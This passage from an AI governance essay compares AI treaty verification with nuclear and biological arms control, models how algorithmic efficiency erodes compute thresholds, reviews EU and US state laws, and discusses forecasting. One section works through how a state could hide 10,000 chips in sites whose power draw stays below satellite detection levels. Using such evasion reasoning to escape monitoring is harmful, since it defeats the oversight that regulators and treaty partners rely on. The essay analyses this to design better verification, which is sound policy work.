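His own comparison also reveals a serious weakness. Nuclear inspectors do not have to work out what a computer program did, so their experience offers no model for that part of the job. Harack and colleagues similarly find that rules about computation pose problems that earlier agreements on sensitive technology did not. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) goes further, arguing that experts can check nuclear measurements independently against objective standards, but that no comparable method can detect harmful AI behaviour before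 it happens. This is a strong objection to a treaty on what models can do, but a weaker one to a treaty on chips, which inspectors can count.

The comparison is weakest on quantities. Physics determines how much plutonium a bomb needs, and the IAEA's critics give figures that differ from its own by at most a factor of eight. If efficiency triples annually, the compute needed for a given AI capability falls by a factor of eight in less than two years. The table starts with developer A's run of 10²⁶ FLOP and shows how much compute the same capability would need later at that rate. The last column shows how much plutonium a bomb would need if that amount fell equally fast.

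| Years later | Training compute (FLOP) | Chips needed for 96 days | Plutonium equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 30,000 | 8 kg |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10,000 | 2.7 kg |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 | 300 g |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 120 | 33 g |

At Ho's estimate of 10× a year, 30 chips would be enough after three years. These figures probably exaggerate how far the requirement can fall, because some of the most valuable innovations are much less effective in small training runs. But nobody knows the minimum needed for any particular capability, whereas physicists can calculate how much plutonium will sustain a chain reaction.

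Baker suggests that an agreement should lower its compute threshold as algorithms improve. An AI inspectorate would then have to keep estimating the efficiency gains that developers hide, whereas the IAEA can use the same significant quantity for decades.

If someone steals 8 kg of plutonium, the plant's accounts should eventually show a gap, but copying a trained model leaves the original in place and every chip at its registered location. Because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, chip accounting can help prevent a state from training a forbidden model but does little to prevent it from using a stolen one.

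### How far do algorithms resemble biological know-how?

Algorithms and biological know-how both depend largely on what people know and carry from job to job. Researchers can also develop both on a small scale, which Barnett found was true of about half of the AI innovations he studied. In both fields, permitted and forbidden research look alike, and companies fear that inspectors would take their secrets to competitors, as the drug industry feared in 2001.

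The history of biological weapons suggests that people are the best source of information about such work. Defectors exposed the Soviet programme and, after years of inspections, most of Iraq's. This supports Scher's emphasis on whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. But such evidence can be slow to appear. Pasechnik defected 14 years after the treaty took effect, and an AI agreement might not have that long.

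In some respects, algorithms are easier to control than biological know-how. A small laboratory can produce a biological weapon, but a new training method can't produce a frontier model without a large number of chips. An agreement can therefore restrict the use of an algorithm even if it can't prevent someone from inventing it. Computers can also record every experiment run on them, whereas work at a biologist's bench isn't recorded automatically. These advantages apply only on monitored chips, and they shrink as the compute needed for a given capability falls.

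In another respect, algorithms are harder to control than biological weapons, because reproducing them takes much less skill. Much biological skill comes from practice, and written instructions are often not enough. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but when it sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993, nobody is known to have fallen ill. Someone who copies a working training program gets every detail, and anyone with suitable chips and data can run it the same day. Adapting it to a different cluster may take expert engineers, but they do not have to rediscover the idea.

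### How inspection systems become stronger

The strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA first inspected only research reactors, then all declared nuclear facilities, and later searched for secret ones. The superpowers first monitored each other by satellite, then allowed inspections of intermediate-range missiles, and then of long-range ones. Baker therefore recommends starting with a limited system for verifying AI, which would accustom governments to inspections and show them whether their secrets stay safe.

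Crises often prompted these changes. Serious negotiations on nuclear weapons followed the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and the Additional Protocol followed the discovery of Iraq's programme. Jane Vaynman's 2026 book, as summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, argues that domestic political uncertainty, caused by events such as a change of leader or social unrest, can also make arms control possible between adversaries.

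An AI agreement would have less time to improve than the IAEA's safeguards did. The IAEA could adopt some changes, such as new equipment, by majority vote, but states had to ratify the Additional Protocol one by one, and many had not done so 25 years later. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a compute threshold that takes five years to revise will by then allow models that would have needed 243 times as much compute when the threshold was set. Negotiators would therefore need to let the inspectorate lower the threshold without a new treaty, and governments would have to accept limits before knowing what they were.

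## What do hidden software gains do to forecasts and compute thresholds?

A rule that limits training compute permits more capable models each year, because better software lowers the compute that any given capability needs. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, the time it takes to fall by a total factor of F is:

**years = ln F ÷ ln r**

The table shows how soon a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need only 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The last column shows how soon it would need only 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which is what the 16 H100-equivalents exempt under MIRI's draft agreement can perform in a year.

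| Efficiency gain per year | Until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough | Until 16 H100s can do it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.3 years | 9 years |
| 3× | 2.1 years | 5.7 years |
| 10× | 1 year | 2.7 years |
| 60× | under 7 months | 1.5 years |

Published estimates span this whole range, partly because they measure different things.

An error in the assumed rate of software progress grows over time. A forecaster who assumes 3× a year when the true rate is 10× will be wrong by a factor of 3.3 after one year, 37 after three and about 410 after five. An outsider may also misjudge the compute of a training run by a factor of seven, but that error stays fixed, and the software error exceeds it after about 19 months.

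### A hidden project with 10,000 chips

Suppose a state hides 10,000 H100-equivalents, the low end of the MIRI researcher's guess about how many chips would escape monitoring. In a year at 40% utilisation they perform:

10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 3.15 × 10⁷ s ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The chips could be housed in inconspicuous buildings. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Two such sites would be enough, and each would draw less than the 10 MW at which satellite images reliably reveal a data centre.

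After three years of efficiency gains at 3× a year, the same chips would achieve what would take 27 times as much compute with today's methods, or 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A developer could get about that much compute from all of Colossus 2 in 90 days. If efficiency grew 10× a year instead, the chips would match 1,000 times as much compute, or 1.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

An isolated project would probably improve more slowly than this. The usual rates describe a whole field, in which thousands of researchers read each other's papers, change employers and copy what works. MIRI's researcher guessed that without the top 500 people, frontier algorithms would improve at about a third of the current rate. If isolation slowed the project by the same amount, its algorithms would improve 3× to 10× in three years instead of 27× to 1,000×. The project would also need some of its chips for experiments. If it set aside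 half, it could use only about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year for training.

The gains may also depend on scale, as Gundlach's experiments suggested. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) trained small models of two sizes to compare innovations that help at every scale with those that help mainly at large scale. Innovations that help at every scale cut the compute needed by a factor of up to 3.5. The large-scale innovations made the smaller models worse and matched the older methods only as the models grew. A project with 10,000 chips is big enough to use today's large-scale methods, but it can't keep enlarging its training runs, so it would miss the part of measured progress that comes from using existing methods at ever larger scale.

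Sanderson and colleagues still conclude that limits on hardware can slow progress but not stop it. They point to DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million GPU-hours to train, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on better chips and performed no better. But DeepSeek could read other developers' research and may have trained on American models' outputs. A secret project could get the same kind of help if the rest of the world carried on with AI research, or if its spies were good enough. The rate of software progress to assume for such a project therefore depends largely on whether everyone else has stopped AI research.

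### What the law requires

In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado traces the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. No model on the market had used that much training compute at the time. xAI's Grok 3 was the first, in February 2025. Three American states have since put the threshold into law, and the EU uses a lower one of 10²⁵ FLOP.

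| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Who can change the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | "Without undue delay" | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | 15 days | Legislature, advised by a state department every year from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ | 72 hours | Probably only the legislature |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 10²⁶ | 72 hours, or 24 if people are in imminent danger | Legislature, advised by a state agency every year from 2029 |

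The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above the compute threshold poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. It must also keep technical documents covering the model's training methods and compute, and give them to the Commission's AI Office on request. The AI Office can therefore get much of the information it would need to estimate a model's efficiency.

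European law also allows for changes in software. The Commission can amend the threshold without a new law, and the Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* adds that the Commission can designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it is less capable than the most advanced models and should be exempt. The Act's preamble also counts compute used to generate synthetic training data, which includes a little of the compute that is otherwise missed when one model is distilled from another.

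The American laws reserve their strictest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around such frameworks, in state laws and abroad. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the main difference is the deadline for reporting an incident, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California.

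Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits when its governor signed a law on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* phases in the duties. From January 2027, a large developer must file a statement listing its owners, addresses and contacts. From January 2028, it must publish its framework and hire an auditor in which it has no financial interest. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send the state a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. This duty is the most useful for detecting hidden progress because it covers models that no customer has seen.

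These requirements would not tell Illinois how efficient a developer's software is. The transparency report for a new model must give its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and a large developer must add summaries of its risk assessments. The report doesn't have to include training compute or methods. The auditor checks whether the developer follows its own framework and the law. Illinois also relies on the developer to count its own FLOP, and outsiders can seldom check that count closely enough.

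The Illinois definition counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, which closes one gap, but distillation remains another. New York's original law covered models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million, as A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains, but legislators dropped that clause in March 2026 and adopted California's wording. A student model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP can therefore fall outside the New York law even if it has most of the abilities of a teacher model that the law covers.

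Setting a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP amounts to assuming that software does not improve. If efficiency has tripled every year since Biden's order, a developer can now match the capability of a 2023 model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP using about 3.7 × 10²⁴. At 10× a year, 10²³ would be enough. Legislators in the three states expected some of this, so California and Illinois will have officials review the law. New York's new oversight office can adopt rules to implement the Act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, but it probably cannot change a number written into the Act itself.

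DeepSeek's models already fall below the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. By the estimate given earlier, DeepSeek-R1 used about a thirtieth of that amount, and a third of the European threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that American government tests found DeepSeek's models far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. This example shows that risky models can fall outside the rules, but a model that is easy to hijack is not necessarily capable of causing a catastrophe.

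Maldonado also worries that the compute threshold will come to cover too many models. Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will have crossed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, and many of their developers would face audits and reports meant for a handful of companies. This is a fair complaint about the burden but a weaker argument about safety, because a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2030 should be more capable than the models legislators had in mind when they chose the number, even though it will be far behind that year's best models.

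Congress may add a national rule, the FRONTIER Act, which would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and would not lower the American threshold. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors proposed in November letting stronger state laws stand.

### Is time running out for compute-based rules?

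In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Barnett asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided they had to. He considers an agreement like MIRI's, with large clusters in monitored data centres, and lists 15 developments that would make it harder to enforce.

Barnett classifies five of the 15 as almost impossible to reverse. Two concern software: continued algorithmic progress, and new methods or inference scaling that make training compute less relevant. The other three are the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, its release, and the release of a model that can spread by itself. Once researchers know a better algorithm, nobody can remove that knowledge, although governments can still tighten a lax inspection system later.

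Efficiency gains weaken the agreement both inside and outside monitored data centres. Inside them, governments can respond by lowering the compute threshold. Elsewhere, a lower threshold has no effect because nobody is checking, so inspectors have to find and monitor ever smaller clusters. Barnett thinks compute-based rules would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a dangerous model.

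Compute thresholds could fail earlier if someone trains a dangerous model before the rules exist. Ordinary training leaves copies of a model on many machines, and the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A state that deleted every copy could not prove to a rival that it had done so. Inspectors would then have to monitor every cluster able to run the model, a much larger job than monitoring those able to train it.

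Barnett gives no date for any of this and argues that nobody can. Governments do not know how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do before someone trains it. He therefore wants governments to act early by tracking chips, keeping the chip supply chain concentrated, developing monitoring hardware, requiring developers to report capabilities and incidents, and talking to China. None of these steps would halt AI development, so they would do fairly little harm if the danger turned out to be small. The case for them does not depend on the fastest estimates of software progress. Even at 3× a year, it would be less than six years before 16 chips could do what takes 10²⁶ FLOP today (see the table at the start of this section).

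One reply is that dangerous capabilities may continue to require a lot of compute. The low figures in that table depend on the assumption that methods proven in huge training runs work equally well in tiny ones, and the experiments on scale suggest otherwise. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, thinks very fast software progress is hard without also scaling up training compute. Scher and Thiergart add that the developers with the most compute may continue to have the most capable models, since they can use the new methods too. In that case, a rule that applies only to the largest developers would still cover frontier models.

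How reassuring this is depends on the type of danger. If an attacker's AI is dangerous only when it is better than the defender's, a small project that stays years behind matters little. But a model that can help a novice make a pathogen is just as dangerous when other people have better models. Ho warns that novices might soon have enough compute to train such a model. The evidence on scale makes Barnett's most extreme case less likely, but a dangerous project with thousands of chips remains quite possible.

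A second reply is that governments can keep lowering the threshold, as Baker suggests, but each cut would cover smaller companies and eventually university laboratories, most of them with no dangerous plans. Governments would also have to choose the pace without knowing the true rate of software progress. If they assumed 3× a year and the truth was 10×, the threshold would be 37 times too high after three years, and the opposite mistake would make it 37 times too low. A lower threshold also would not affect models that people had already downloaded.

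Other critics would rely less on compute. LawAI, a legal think tank, calls compute thresholds an "excellent initial filter" and would combine them with capability tests. Maldonado wants Congress to have the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on capabilities and update it regularly. Efficiency gains would not make such a definition obsolete, because it targets dangerous capabilities directly. But regulators can't test a model until it has been trained, while a developer can calculate compute before training starts. Failing a test is also weak evidence that a model lacks the capability.

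An earlier Carnegie Endowment paper (2025) proposes instead regulating the large companies that build the most powerful models, as American law already does with banks and insurers. The rules would still cover a company that spends billions on AI however efficient its training becomes, and they could cover its internal models too. They would miss a small company that distils a dangerous model. If the test were revenue, as it is in the state laws, they would also miss a new laboratory with rich investors and no revenue.

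These alternatives address Barnett's argument well for domestic law, where regulators know the companies and can demand their records. They help much less against a foreign state's hidden project, which has no revenue to report and would not submit its models for testing. Enforcing an international agreement would still require finding the chips, which gets harder as software improves.

### How should forecasters allow for software they can't see?

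The faster software improves, the more a forecast based on compute alone will overestimate the time until a capability arrives. Suppose a capability needs 1,000 times the effective compute of today's best model, and training compute keeps growing fivefold a year.

| Software progress per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Time until the capability arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5× | 4.3 years |
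| 2× | 10× | 3 years |
| 3× | 15× | 2.6 years |
| 10× | 50× | 1.8 years |
| 50× | 250× | 1.3 years |

A forecaster who ignored software progress in this example would predict arrival 1.3 to 3 years too late. The assumed rates of software progress in the table differ by a factor of 25, but the arrival dates differ by less than two years, so a forecast can be useful even when the rate is very uncertain.

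Allowing too little for software causes the same problem. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast when transformative AI would arrive by estimating the compute needed to train it, based on comparisons with the human brain and other biological systems. Her median date was about 2050. Epoch AI cites an argument that this was more than a decade too late because she underestimated software progress, and puts her latest estimate in the 2030s. Her caution was sensible, since developers may improve faster on benchmarks than on real tasks, but applying a single low figure for software progress over decades moved the whole forecast.

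Forecasters should give a range and state whether it measures catch-up or frontier progress and whether it includes post-training. Ho's estimate is 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. Projecting it over three years also requires an assumption about how the uncertainty in one year relates to the next. If the true rate is unknown but steady, the interval for the total gain runs from 8× (2³) to 125,000× (50³). If each year's rate varies independently, high and low years partly cancel and the interval narrows to about 60× to 16,000×. The wider interval is the better default because most of the uncertainty is about measurement, and an estimate that is too low this year will probably be too low next year for the same reason.

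If a treaty or a chip shortage might freeze training runs at their present size, forecasters need a separate, lower estimate of software gains for that case, because part of the usual 10× a year probably comes from scaling up.

The upper end of the range also depends on whether AI begins to do most AI research. Economists describe the returns to software research with a number r, defined so that doubling all research effort to date multiplies efficiency by 2ʳ. If r is above 1, automated research could accelerate by building on its own gains. According to Epoch AI, published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Many of them assume software progress of 3× a year, so a faster rate would raise them. They also credit researchers with gains that came from larger training runs, and correcting this would lower them. Ho thinks limited compute will probably be a strong bottleneck, but gives about a 15%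 chance to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold software gain in a single year. A forecaster who agrees should state that chance separately, because a median with ordinary error bars would hide it.

Some evidence can narrow the range, but it arrives at very different times.

| Indicator | What would raise the estimate | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Models with published training compute | Last year's best scores for far less compute, without a stronger teacher | At release for open models; for closed ones, often never |
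| Capability trend across many models | Faster improvement without faster growth in compute | Two or three months after the change reaches public models |
| Prices at fixed performance | A fall that cheaper chips and thinner margins cannot explain | At release, or later if the provider keeps the savings |
| Companies' figures on automated research | More work led by AI, together with better compute efficiency | When the company chooses; Anthropic published its August figure in September |
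| Experiments with old and new methods | Larger gains than earlier experiments found, especially at large scale | One to two years after the newest methods tested |

Except for the companies' own figures, the indicators can detect a closed model's gains only after its release, so the time before release adds to each indicator's delay. If a developer uses a new method internally for six months before releasing the resulting model, forecasters will underestimate the best software by a factor of 1.7 if software improves 3× a year, or 3.2 if it improves 10× a year. Forecasters can correct for this by estimating the usual gap between training and release, then projecting the trend to today before projecting it into the future. The gap may widen if companies hold back more of their best models, so forecasters should check their estimate against each new disclosure about internal use.
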